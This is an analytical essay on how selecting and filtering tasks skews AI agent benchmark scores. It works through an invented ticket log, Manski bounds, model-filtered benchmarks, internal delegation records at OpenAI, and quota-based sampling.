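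The same thing happens with data about AI systems. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they got from a chatbot. Because all the ratings were known, they could compare a deliberately biased sample with the true value. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others. When they sampled 5% of the data, the correlation between being picked and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. Drawing more responses didn't remove the error, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

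By Meng's formula, a correlation of 0.029 at 5% retention moves an average by about an eighth of a standard deviation. For an agent that solves around half its tickets, that would be about six percentage points. Kawano and colleagues also point out that nobody can check the selection, or a correction for it, using only the selected items. They recommend probability sampling, in which every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

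### An invented log of 1,000 tickets

To see what correlation a plausible set of filters might produce, suppose a lab has 1,000 tickets from one quarter (all numbers here are invented). Half are self-contained code changes, and the rest need the cluster, team context or open-ended judgement. Assume that the agent's success rates reflect the access it would have at work, and that evaluators are no more likely to keep an easy ticket than a hard one of the same type.

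| Type of ticket | Tickets | Agent solves | Retention rate | Kept | Kept and solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained code change | 500 | 80% | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| Needs the cluster | 200 | 40% | 2% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Needs team context | 200 | 30% | 2% | 4 | 1.2 |
| Needs open-ended judgement | 100 | 20% | 1% | 1 | 0.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 56% | 10.9% | 109 | 83 |

On average over many possible runs, the agent solves 83 of the 109 kept tickets, or 76%, compared with 56% of the whole log. Selection therefore inflates the score by 20 percentage points.

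The identity gives the same answer. The average of K × S is 0.083, and the retention rate times the overall success rate is 0.109 × 0.56, or about 0.061. The covariance is the difference, about 0.022, and dividing it by the retention rate gives 0.20. In Meng's form, the middle term is 2.86 and the standard deviation is 0.496, so the correlation must be about 0.14.

The score is 20 points off even though the correlation between a ticket being kept and the agent being able to solve it is only 0.14. The correlation is weak because many solvable tickets were dropped, including 400 code changes of which the agent would have solved 320. But code changes make up 92% of the kept tickets and only half of the log, which is enough to shift the score.

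The example assumes that evaluators select only by ticket type. If they also preferred tidier tickets among the code changes, and the agent therefore solved 85% of the ones they kept, the score would rise to 81% and the inflation to 25 points. A lab that compared only the mix of types would miss the extra five points.

Ordinary error bars don't account for this bias. A standard 95% interval around 83 out of 109 runs from about 68% to 84%, well above the true 56%. With ten times as many tickets and the same filters, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 79%, making the lab more confident in an equally wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. Applied here, his calculation for the voters shows that the 109 selected tickets give an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of about six.

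Running the agent more often on each ticket doesn't correct the selection bias either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats every task as having its own probability of success for a given agent and grader. Ten runs per ticket would give the lab better estimates of those probabilities for the tickets in its set, and so make its 76% very precise, but they couldn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tickets.

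### Limits when nothing is known about dropped tickets

The lab in the example doesn't have the full table. It knows only that it had 1,000 tickets, kept 109 and saw the agent solve 83 of those. For this situation, the economist Charles Manski works out what the data establish before adding any assumptions. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he gets the lower and upper limits by filling in the missing outcomes with the worst and best possible values.

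The agent's true success rate is 83 out of 1,000, or 8%, if it would fail all 891 dropped tickets, and 974 out of 1,000, or 97%, if it would solve them all. So the evaluation by itself shows only that the agent can do between 8% and 97% of the work. The range is always as wide as the share of tickets dropped, here 89 percentage points. Meta's pipeline kept at most 1% of the work. If a pipeline keeps 1% and the agent scores 58%, its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%.

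Few people would believe the ends of these ranges, since an agent that solves 76% of the kept tickets will surely solve some of the others. That belief doesn't come from the data, and Manski's method requires stating such beliefs explicitly. The next table shows how much two assumptions would narrow the range.

| Assumption | Possible success rate on all 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 97% |
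| The agent does no better on dropped tickets than on kept ones | 8% to 76% |
| The kept code changes are typical of all code changes | 40% to 89% |
| Both | 40% to 76% |

The first assumption is plausible when filters remove hard work, but it would be wrong if evaluators had also thrown out easy tickets. A random draw of code changes would justify the second. Reweighting assumes that kept tickets are typical within all four types, which would give a single figure of 56%. In this example, one ticket would have to represent all 100 that need open-ended judgement.

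Stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions, but fewer people have reason to accept those conclusions. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The assumption that missing outcomes resemble observed ones within each type is especially awkward because the observed data can never refute it. A lab that reports that AI can do 76% of its work makes the even stronger assumption that the dropped tickets as a whole are just like the kept ones, usually without stating it.

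### Level and growth

A biased benchmark measures progress between models correctly if its bias stays constant. If every score is 20 points too high, the difference between two models' scores is still right. The bias stays constant only if agents improve equally, on average, on kept and discarded tickets. The change in inflation equals the covariance between whether a ticket is kept and how much agents improve on it, divided by the retention rate.

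Suppose a later model raises the success rates on the four types to 90%, 60%, 50% and 40%. The success rate on the whole log rises 15 points, from 56% to 71%, while the score on the kept tickets rises only 11 points, from 76% to 87%. The evaluation therefore makes the agent look more capable than it is, but slower to improve. The score on the kept tickets rises less largely because code changes had only 20 points left to gain, while the dropped work had much more.

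An earlier model would give the opposite impression. The first column adds one that solved 40%, 10%, 5% and 0% of the four types.

| | Earlier model | Original agent | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 23% | 56% | 71% |
| Kept tickets | 37% | 76% | 87% |
| Score inflation | 14 points | 20 points | 16 points |

Between the first two models, the score rises by 39 points and the true rate by 33. So the same task set first exaggerates progress and then understates it. Anyone who saw progress slow on the kept tickets could easily mistake a shortage of unsolved easy tickets for a limit on AI.

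Between the original agent and the later model, failures fall by nearly half on the kept tickets, from 24% to 13%, but by only a third on the whole log, from 44% to 29%. Someone who saw only the kept tickets would therefore overestimate progress if they tracked failure rates and underestimate it if they tracked success rates.

Manski's limits are no more helpful for measuring growth. If nothing is known about the dropped tickets, the true change between these two models could be anything from a fall of 88 points to a rise of 90. Even assuming the later model solves every ticket the older one solved, the gain could be as small as one point.

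METR's data are more encouraging, since agents improved about equally on messy and tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues measure progress by an agent's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. On their tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Even if selection made every model's horizon three times too long, the doubling time would still be correct.

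An error that differs between weak and strong models distorts the doubling time. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues used the annotators' time estimates, which were furthest below the contractors' times on the easiest tasks. Since weak models mostly solve easy tasks, their horizons were probably underestimated, which made progress look faster than it was.

Many evaluators drop tasks that all other models solve, or that none do, to keep a benchmark informative. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which examines what researchers can infer from time-horizon curves, finds that this generally introduces selection bias.

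Kwa and colleagues forecast when agents would handle month-long software tasks, and resampled their tasks, runs and models to see how far the date moved. The middle 80% of the dates spanned about two years. But they attributed most of their uncertainty to things the resampling couldn't capture, including whether their tasks represented real work. Resampling a skewed set of tasks doesn't remove the skew, because every new sample is drawn from the same set.

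Selection may distort model rankings less than it distorts score levels or growth. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compares two selected versions of SWE-bench with the larger sets they came from. Among 276 pairs of AI systems, four changed order in SWE-bench Lite and two in SWE-bench Verified. Random subsets of the same size produce about as many changes, and Li could not establish that any pair had truly reversed. The gaps between systems did change, however. A lab that only wants to know which of two models is better therefore needs to worry less about selection than one that wants to know how much of its work either model could do.

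### Discarding tasks that models already solve

Selection lowers a score when evaluators are more likely to keep hard tickets than easy ones. Asking teams for their worst delays would have this effect, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A is probably an example. A more common method is to try candidate tasks on existing models and discard those the models solve. This is reasonable, since a task that every model can do is useless for telling models apart.

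OpenAI used models' performance to decide which draft questions to change or discard for FrontierScience, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to *FrontierScience* (2026), if an internal OpenAI model answered a draft olympiad-style question correctly, the writer had to change it. For the longer research questions, OpenAI discarded or heavily modified any on which a model scored highly. OpenAI expects the resulting evaluation to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others" (*Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025).

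That bias makes close results hard to interpret. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 77% for GPT-5.2 on the 100 published olympiad-style questions and 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's real lead could be larger if OpenAI filtered the questions using a closely related model. OpenAI doesn't say which models it filtered against or how many questions this removed, so readers can't correct for the effect.

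In the invented log, suppose evaluators first keep 109 tickets as before, then run the agent once on each and discard the roughly 83 it solves, leaving about 26. Its score on a second attempt at these tickets depends on how consistent it is. If it has the same chance of solving every ticket of a given type on every attempt, it scores 69%, still 13 points too high. If it always solves the same tickets and fails the rest, it scores zero, 56 points too low. So evaluators may not know whether the score is too high or too low, even if they know every filter they applied.

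The discard rule also exaggerates the improvement from one model to the next. If the original agent is perfectly consistent, and the later model solves every ticket the original solved and more, the score on those 26 tickets rises from zero to 45%, while the true gain is 15 percentage points. Scores on a new evaluation built this way will tend to start low and rise quickly, partly because its makers removed the tickets the old model could solve.

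Filtering with several models reduces the effect on each one. Some benchmarks keep a task only if fewer than half of a panel of models solve it. As Li explains, one model's result then matters only when the other models are one solve short of removing the task. In those cases, the task is removed if the model solves it and kept if it fails. A model therefore never gains from its own result in the filter, as long as evaluators score the same answers they used to filter.

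Li measured this penalty by drawing random panels from stored results and comparing each member's score with the score it would have had if an outside model had voted instead. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, members lost an average of 4.07 points on eight-model panels and 0.39 on 96-model panels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

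Using new answers from the same model doesn't fully avoid the problem. When Li let models vote with their answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and scored them on another version, members of eight-model panels still lost 1.24 points. Models related to panel members can lose points too. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel. This effect is small, but it matters to an AI lab because the models it has for filtering are mostly earlier versions of the one it wants to test.

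The filter may move a stronger model's score much less. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions designed to prevent models from guessing the answer from the options alone. Its makers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, got only 20.4% right. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, got 51.5% right on the same items, also without seeing the question.

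### Faulty tasks and errors that cancel

Errors in grading add to score inflation, and tests that reject correct work can offset some of it.

Such faults are common enough to affect scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

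Some of that rise may itself come from selection, because the audit agent may flag sound tasks that are merely difficult. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently listed. Of its own 24 findings on those tasks, 14 closely matched the maintainers' list. Some of the other 10 may have been real faults that the maintainers missed, so the agent's accuracy is probably better than 14 out of 24, but not all of the 9.9% can safely count as a correction.

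Faults don't always lower the score. If the roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI considers broken were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 70%. But the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must be passing some of those tasks, either because the tests are weak or because models guess or remember details that the description leaves out.

In the invented log, suppose the tests wrongly reject a tenth of the agent's correct solutions and never accept a wrong one. The reported score is then 69% instead of 76%, and the error shrinks from 20 points to 13. Repairing the tests would move the score further from the true 56%, but it is still worthwhile because the lab would then know that the remaining error is due to selection. If the tests rejected slightly more than a quarter of correct solutions, the two errors would cancel and the lab would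 report the correct 56%, but only until somebody fixed the tests or the next model improved more on some types of work than on others.

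## Checking the task set against the work it left out

A lab could calculate its score inflation exactly if it knew how the agent would do on the dropped tickets, but an ordinary evaluation doesn't measure that. The easiest check is to compare kept and dropped tickets on features the lab has already recorded, which doesn't require running an agent. Having agents attempt a random sample of the dropped tickets gives much better evidence but takes far more staff time. A lab whose researchers use agents every day can also compare the score with how often those agents succeed at real work. This covers more work than any trial could, but somebody has to judge the outcomes of a great many sessions, and the sessions have their own selection problem.

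### Comparing recorded features

For most tickets, a lab can look up the type of work, the number of people who took part, the length of the discussion, the computing time of any linked jobs, and how long the ticket stayed open. If the work ended in a code change, the lab can also count the files and lines changed. Evaluators then compare these features between the kept and dropped tickets.

In the invented log of 1,000 tickets, the types of work alone would reveal the problem.

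| Type of ticket | Share of the 109 kept | Share of the 891 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained code change | 92% | 45% |
| Needs the cluster | 4% | 22% |
| Needs team context | 4% | 22% |
| Needs open-ended judgement | 1% | 11% |

The comparison can't show how much this matters, because it contains no information about the agent.

Lines of code are easy to count, but only tickets that ended in a code change have any, so comparing tickets by lines of code ignores investigations, plans and abandoned experiments. Logged hours can also mislead, since METR's contractors needed many times as long as the maintainers for the same small jobs. The number of people involved and the length of the discussion are available for nearly every ticket and are probably the best easy signs that a ticket depends on team context. But a long discussion sometimes means colleagues have written down everything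 an agent would need.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for public tasks. To test how coding agents do when requests are as sparse as the ones developers really type, the researchers started with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, sorted the text of each description into kinds of information, and made versions with some kinds missing. This works only if the original description contains every kind. A bug report needed five: the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the problem, the software environment, and anything else, such as links or dates. A feature request needed three: the request, the motivation, and anything else.

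Only 302 descriptions were complete. Another 101 bug reports were missing only the environment, which Kim and colleagues filled in from the task's container. Quality checks then removed 22 tasks, leaving 381 kept and 848 dropped. Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of their seven models, on both groups using the original descriptions.

| | 381 kept tasks | 848 dropped tasks |
|---|---|---|
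| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Average lines changed in the accepted solution | 134 | 94 |
| Median lines changed | 62 | 38 |
| Repositories | 21 | 23 |
| Effective number of repositories | 13.9 | 11.0 |

The effective number of repositories measures how evenly the tasks are spread. To calculate it, Kim and colleagues squared each repository's share of the tasks, added the squares, and divided 1 by the total. Two repositories with half the tasks each give 2, and a split of 90% and 10% gives 1.2. The dropped group has the lower figure mainly because 22.5% of its tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, while no repository supplies more than 12.3% of the kept tasks.

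The kept tasks were therefore no easier, smaller or more concentrated than the dropped ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that their selection was not biased, but it is more accurate to say that it was not biased towards easy tasks. The model solved about 60.2% of all 1,229 tasks, so its score on the kept ones underestimates its score on the whole pool by 6.3 percentage points. The nine-point difference in score between the kept and dropped tasks has a margin of error of roughly six points, so it is probably not due to chance. This difference does little harm to the study's main purpose, which is to compare different wordings of the same task.

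The published counts also suggest part of the cause. Feature requests needed only three kinds of information, so 49% of them were kept, compared with 23% of bug fixes. Feature requests also had larger solutions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 48.3% of the kept ones, against 59.4% of the kept bug fixes. The rule checked only whether descriptions were complete, but it made the set harder by changing the mix of work.

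Restoring the original mix of bug fixes and feature requests would raise the score on the kept tasks only to 55.9%, closing about a third of the gap. The rest must come from differences within the two types. The source of the tasks may be one cause, since Kim and colleagues describe the SWE-bench Pro tasks as more difficult. A lab that checked only the shares of bug fixes and feature requests would have missed most of the gap.

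### What RealSWE can't show about dropped work

The comparison is seriously limited because both groups came from benchmarks that other people had already filtered. All 1,229 tasks had a description, a working container and tests, and developers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified for clarity. Kim and colleagues therefore checked only the last of many filters. In the restaurant example, this is like comparing diners who paid by card with diners who paid in cash, when both groups had stayed to eat.

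RealSWE can't show whether agents do worse on work that a program can't check, because a program could check all 848 dropped tasks. To find out, a lab has to compare the tickets it kept with everything in the original record, including the items it removed first.

Kim and colleagues made one comparison with data from outside the benchmarks, using 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions in which developers work with coding agents. In 88% of these requests, the developer stated the problem or the desired feature and added at most miscellaneous detail. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. Among bug reports, 5% of the SWE-chat requests described the desired behaviour, compared with 74% in the benchmarks.

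They then rewrote the 381 tasks to contain the same kinds of information as real requests, to test whether the difference mattered. All seven models scored lower, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and 6.4 on average. This supports the view that keeping only well-specified tickets inflates scores. However, the test didn't include the strongest models available at the time, and the agents couldn't ask questions. Developers at work can answer an agent's question in a few seconds, so sparse requests may reduce performance less in practice.

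The rewriting also gives evidence about which features are worth recording. Removing the desired behaviour from bug reports lowered success by an average of 8.0 points across the four models tested on this. Removing the environment details or the steps to reproduce the bug made no consistent difference, although such details can make a report much longer. Evaluators who compare only ticket length could therefore find a large difference that hardly affects agents, or miss a small one that does affect them. Recording whether each ticket states the desired behaviour would be more useful.

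In the same study, a filter lowered the score and a style of description raised it by a similar amount, so evaluators can't work out the direction of the skew just by listing their filters.

Two groups of tickets could match on every recorded feature and still differ in difficulty. The data-loader bug and a bug that appears once a week for no obvious reason might both have a short discussion and a three-line fix by one engineer. The second would be far harder for an agent to diagnose, but the ticket system might not show that.

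### Trying a random sample of dropped tickets

With a trial on dropped tickets, nobody has to know in advance which features make a ticket hard. Kim and colleagues could run a model on every task they had dropped, since all of them still had tests. Many dropped internal tickets have no tests, so people must grade the attempts. The agent also needs the access it would have at work, or the trial will repeat the restrictions that led evaluators to drop the tickets.

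A lab could run the trial like this:

1. Evaluators list every dropped ticket and draw a sample with a random number generator. They may not swap an awkward ticket for a more convenient one, because that would bring the old filter back.
2. Someone who knows the work writes down what would count as done before any attempt starts. For "make the results page less confusing", it might be that three colleagues can find a particular figure without help.
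3. Engineers restore the code, documents and chats to their state when the ticket opened, so that the agent can't look up the answer. They give it a limited amount of cluster time and supervise what it does there.
4. A colleague answers the agent's questions as they would answer a new team member's, and keeps a record of the answers.
5. Another colleague grades the result, if possible without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it.
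6. A random sample of kept tickets goes through the same procedure.

Reviewers need to grade the kept tickets too, even though those tickets already have a score. That score comes from tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the attempts that passed. If reviewers graded only the dropped tickets, the lab would mistake some of the reviewers' strictness for a difference between the kept and dropped tickets.

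Some tickets will be impossible to attempt again. The logs of an old training run may be gone, and nobody can recreate the conversation about the pointless experiment. Leaving these tickets out of the calculation means assuming that they resemble the others. Suppose six of 30 sampled tickets can't be attempted and the agent solves 12 of the other 24. Its success rate on all 30 is then between 40% and 60%, depending on how it would have done on the six.

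Using new tickets reduces this problem. The lab can pick a random share of incoming work and give it to an agent before any person starts. The logs are still there, colleagues still remember what they want, and no solution exists for the agent to find. But a person may have to redo the work, so a lab would hesitate to include urgent failures. Exempting urgent tickets would also remove them from the sample, so the lab should report how many it exempted.

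### What 30 or 100 attempts can reveal

In the invented log, the agent would solve 477 of the 891 dropped tickets, or 54%, but the evaluators don't know this. The next table shows what they could conclude from a typical sample, assuming for simplicity that tests and reviewers agree about what counts as solved. Each range is a 95% confidence interval.

| Dropped tickets attempted | Solved | Success on all dropped tickets | Success on the whole log | Score inflation |
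|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0% to 100% | 8% to 97% | −21 to 68 points |
| 30 | 16 | 36% to 70% | 41% to 70% | 6 to 36 points |
| 100 | 53 | 43% to 62% | 47% to 64% | 12 to 29 points |

To get the success rate on the whole log, evaluators multiply the rate on dropped tickets by 891, add the 83 kept tickets the agent solved, and divide by 1,000. The first row gives Manski's limits, which hold with certainty. Thirty attempts at dropped tickets narrow that range from 89 percentage points to about 30, without assuming that dropped tickets resemble kept ones.

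In about four samples out of five, 30 attempts would be enough to show that the reported 76% is too high. In the rest, the agent would solve so many of the sampled tickets that the evaluators couldn't rule out an unbiased score. With 100 attempts they would almost always detect the inflation, but they still couldn't tell whether it was 12 points or 29. Halving that range would take about 400 attempts. For many decisions the first 30 are probably the most valuable, because they can reveal a very misleading score with a moderate amount of work.

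Small samples are much worse at showing which types of work an agent struggles with. If live incidents make up 2% of the dropped tickets, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. Three failures on three incidents would also prove little, since an agent that solves half of all incidents would fail three in a row one time in eight. To judge performance on incidents, evaluators would have to sample extra ones, then weight them by their actual share of the dropped tickets when calculating the overall figure.

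Even a sample with no successes helps estimate an upper limit on the agent's success rate. If the agent solves none of 30 tickets, its true success rate on such work is probably below 10%. If it solves none of 100, the rate is probably below 3%.

The check mainly takes staff time. If restoring, supervising and grading each ticket takes three hours, 100 tickets would take 300 hours, or most of two months for one person. Old investigations could take much longer. But evaluators can learn a lot by reading the failures. If most happened because the agent lacked permission to open a log, the lab could fix that within a week, and its estimate of what agents can do would change quickly. Wrong diagnoses made with all the evidence available would be a longer-lasting problem.

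### OpenAI's record of delegated work

Once researchers give agents real work every day, a lab has a record much larger than any trial. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimated success rates for the work its own researchers had given to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

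| Work given to agents | Period in 2026 | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

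Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, and serving means delivering those answers to users.

These figures are far below what OpenAI's older task set would suggest. OpenAI retired Monorepo-Bench in July because it was nearly saturated, but three months later OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. We would expect this gap if the benchmark's tasks were easier than everyday work. But researchers may also give vaguer instructions than the benchmark did, and step in when they dislike work that would have passed its tests. The gap is evidence that the benchmark's scores were skewed upward, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of tickets.

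For serving code, the best models succeeded on 75% of attempts at SWE-Serve, while OpenAI's agents succeeded on 25% of attempts at the same broad kind of work. Serving at OpenAI's scale may largely involve the multi-machine work that SWE-Serve left out. The code, the models and the definition of success also differ, so the 50-point gap is not a measurement of selection bias. It still gives a lab good reason to doubt a high score on serving tasks that all fit on one machine.

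By contrast, agents are very good at monitoring training runs, which an evaluation confined to a container would normally leave out because it depends on the cluster. If a lab dropped equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, agents with normal access would succeed at 52% of them. They would succeed at 65.5% if there were three monitoring tasks for every serving task, and at 38.5% if the ratio were reversed. The cluster filter could therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which cluster work the lab mostly does. Noticing a problem in a run is also a much smaller job than finding its cause, which took the engineer in the running example four days.

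### Selection inside the record

Researchers choose what to delegate, so even a complete record of agents' work is a selected sample of all work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, and that the figures therefore don't isolate changes in capability.

As an extreme example, suppose that in March researchers delegated 100 tasks of two to four hours and agents completed 23. By October the researchers had learned to recognise 50 tasks that agents always fail, and they stopped delegating those. Agents that hadn't improved would now complete 23 out of 50, or 46%, so the change in delegation alone would produce the same figures that OpenAI reported.

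This almost certainly isn't what happened, because models improved a lot in 2026. The opposite change is at least as likely. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often than before. Sorting tasks by length removes some of that effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clear they are. If researchers gave better agents messier work, the true improvement was larger than the table shows.

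The September analysis also lacked results for some of the delegated work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, looked only at tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and left uncertain cases out of its charts. If the classifier could judge 60 of 100 sessions and counted 30 successes, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

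The uncertain sessions are unlikely to be a random sample. Explanations of strange results and advice about which experiment to run next often lack the clear outcome of a code change that colleagues accept. The record that the lab wanted to use as a check on the evaluation may therefore leave out the same kind of uncheckable work that the evaluation does. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the exclusion may not apply to those figures in the same way.

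One of the September charts also left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This makes sense statistically, because small groups give unreliable percentages. But a similar cut-off in a breakdown by type of work would remove work that only a few specialists do, such as writing low-level code for a new chip, even if it is important.

Mistakes by the classifier would make success rates for different types of work look closer together than they are. If it misjudged one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true success rate of 79% would appear as 73%, and a true rate of 25% would appear as 30%. The lab could estimate this error by checking a random sample of the classifier's judgements by hand.

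Lastly, evaluators must decide how to count successes that needed help. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report had needed at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate by more than half. Task sets normally allow no help, but their prompts are written with care, and an intervention at work may just supply a detail that such a prompt would have contained. A fairer check than the unaided rate would separate interventions that clarified the request from those that corrected the agent's mistakes.

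### Disagreement over the gap

OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original public tasks, which are easier and more verifiable, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article adds that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

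Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets it as evidence against influential forecasts of AI progress, arguing that the need for automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. To measure the effect, Naam compares agents' time horizons at 80% success instead of 50%. An estimate based on benchmark results gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal record and 177 times that in Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

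Even the smaller ratios make the gap look more dramatic than a difference in success rates would. In OpenAI's October figures, success fell by only 11 percentage points from one band to the next, which has tasks twice as long. At that rate, a task set that inflated scores by 22 points would make the horizon four times too long. The 26.7 hours was also extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks, not measured directly on tasks of that length.

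Another objection, which Naam discusses in a response to critics, is that some everyday tasks are impossible. A request may be out of date or need a permission the agent doesn't have. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark makers rightly try to remove such tasks, so part of the gap between benchmark and everyday scores may come from this correction and part from inflated benchmark scores. To separate the two, a lab could check how many of the failed everyday tasks a person later completed.

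Naam has stronger evidence that the skew exists than for how large it is. The comparison also supports Naam's more limited claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but the internal record would understate that growth if researchers were delegating harder work over those months.

Outsiders can make such comparisons only where a company publishes its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes METR's examination of internal evidence at Anthropic. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic's reason is real, but outsiders can't use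 the hidden evidence to judge whether a score on selected tasks matches everyday work. METR also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

### METR's tasks that need judgement

A record of delegated work contains few attempts at high-level planning. Evaluators who want to know how agents handle it have to write the tasks themselves and ask people to judge the answers.

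*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) checked METR's task set against the work it had left out, as part of METR's November update on what public models can do. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that need judgement and bear on automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

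Designing an evaluation is real research work at an AI lab, and the fail-to-pass rule would exclude it. The result therefore supports the view that requiring automatic checks leaves out work that agents are worse at. METR found this while models' results on verifiable tasks were still improving exponentially, so a lab that looked only at those tasks could easily have missed it.

How much the result shows depends on how strict METR's standard was. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human solutions that their projects had once accepted. Researchers who know a lot about evaluations may be even stricter, and many designs by competent people might not have impressed them either. The comparison with people on the philosophical arguments is more informative on this point, although scoring philosophy is less like a lab's daily work.

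Models are also improving at this work. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard for a design METR's staff would want to use. If models' judgement keeps improving while their scores on routine code changes approach the maximum, an evaluation limited to checkable work will understate progress, as it did for the later model in the invented log.

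Two kinds of task are too few to give a success rate for all judgement work, and METR didn't draw them at random from a lab's dropped tickets. They are evidence for the direction of the skew but don't measure its size. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is that expert grading is slow, which keeps samples small. If reviewers found one of 12 designs from an old model useful and three of 12 from a new one, the difference could easily be luck.

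## Building a less skewed task set and stating what its score shows

Evaluators can avoid much of the skew by deciding how many tasks of each type they need before they find out which tickets are easy to convert. This takes more resources than collecting whatever passes the filters, because the missing types usually need human graders or cluster time. Reweighting the scores of an existing set takes far fewer resources, but it works badly for types of work the set barely contains.

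### Setting quotas before filtering

A quota is the number of tasks that a set should contain of one type of work. A set of 110 tasks that matched the invented log of 1,000 tickets would have 55 self-contained code changes, 22 tasks that need the cluster, 22 that need team context and 11 that need open-ended judgement. Evaluators could build it like this:

1. They save a copy of the whole record for the chosen period and assign every ticket to a type of work.
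2. They set a quota for each type from the work mix.
3. They put the tickets of each type in random order and try to turn them into tasks, starting at the top.
4. Whenever they drop a ticket, they log the reason and move on to the next ticket of the same type.
5. If a type runs short, they pay for human grading or cluster time instead of filling its places with code changes.
6. They leave any remaining places empty and report them.

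Saving the list of tickets before sampling stops evaluators from quietly changing which tickets are on it once they know which ones are awkward. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, took this precaution when checking its automatic judges against human readers. It fixed a list of 1,440 agent outputs, then drew 240 of them, with at most two from any one task. A lab could set a similar limit on tickets from one project, so that a migration split into 20 tickets doesn't fill most of a quota.

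Without quotas, people tend to build tasks in the fields they know. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations and found far more emphasis on programming than its share of human labour and economic value would justify. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, avoided this within its own field by surveying bankers, picking workflows they considered valuable, and setting each workflow's share before contributors wrote any tasks.

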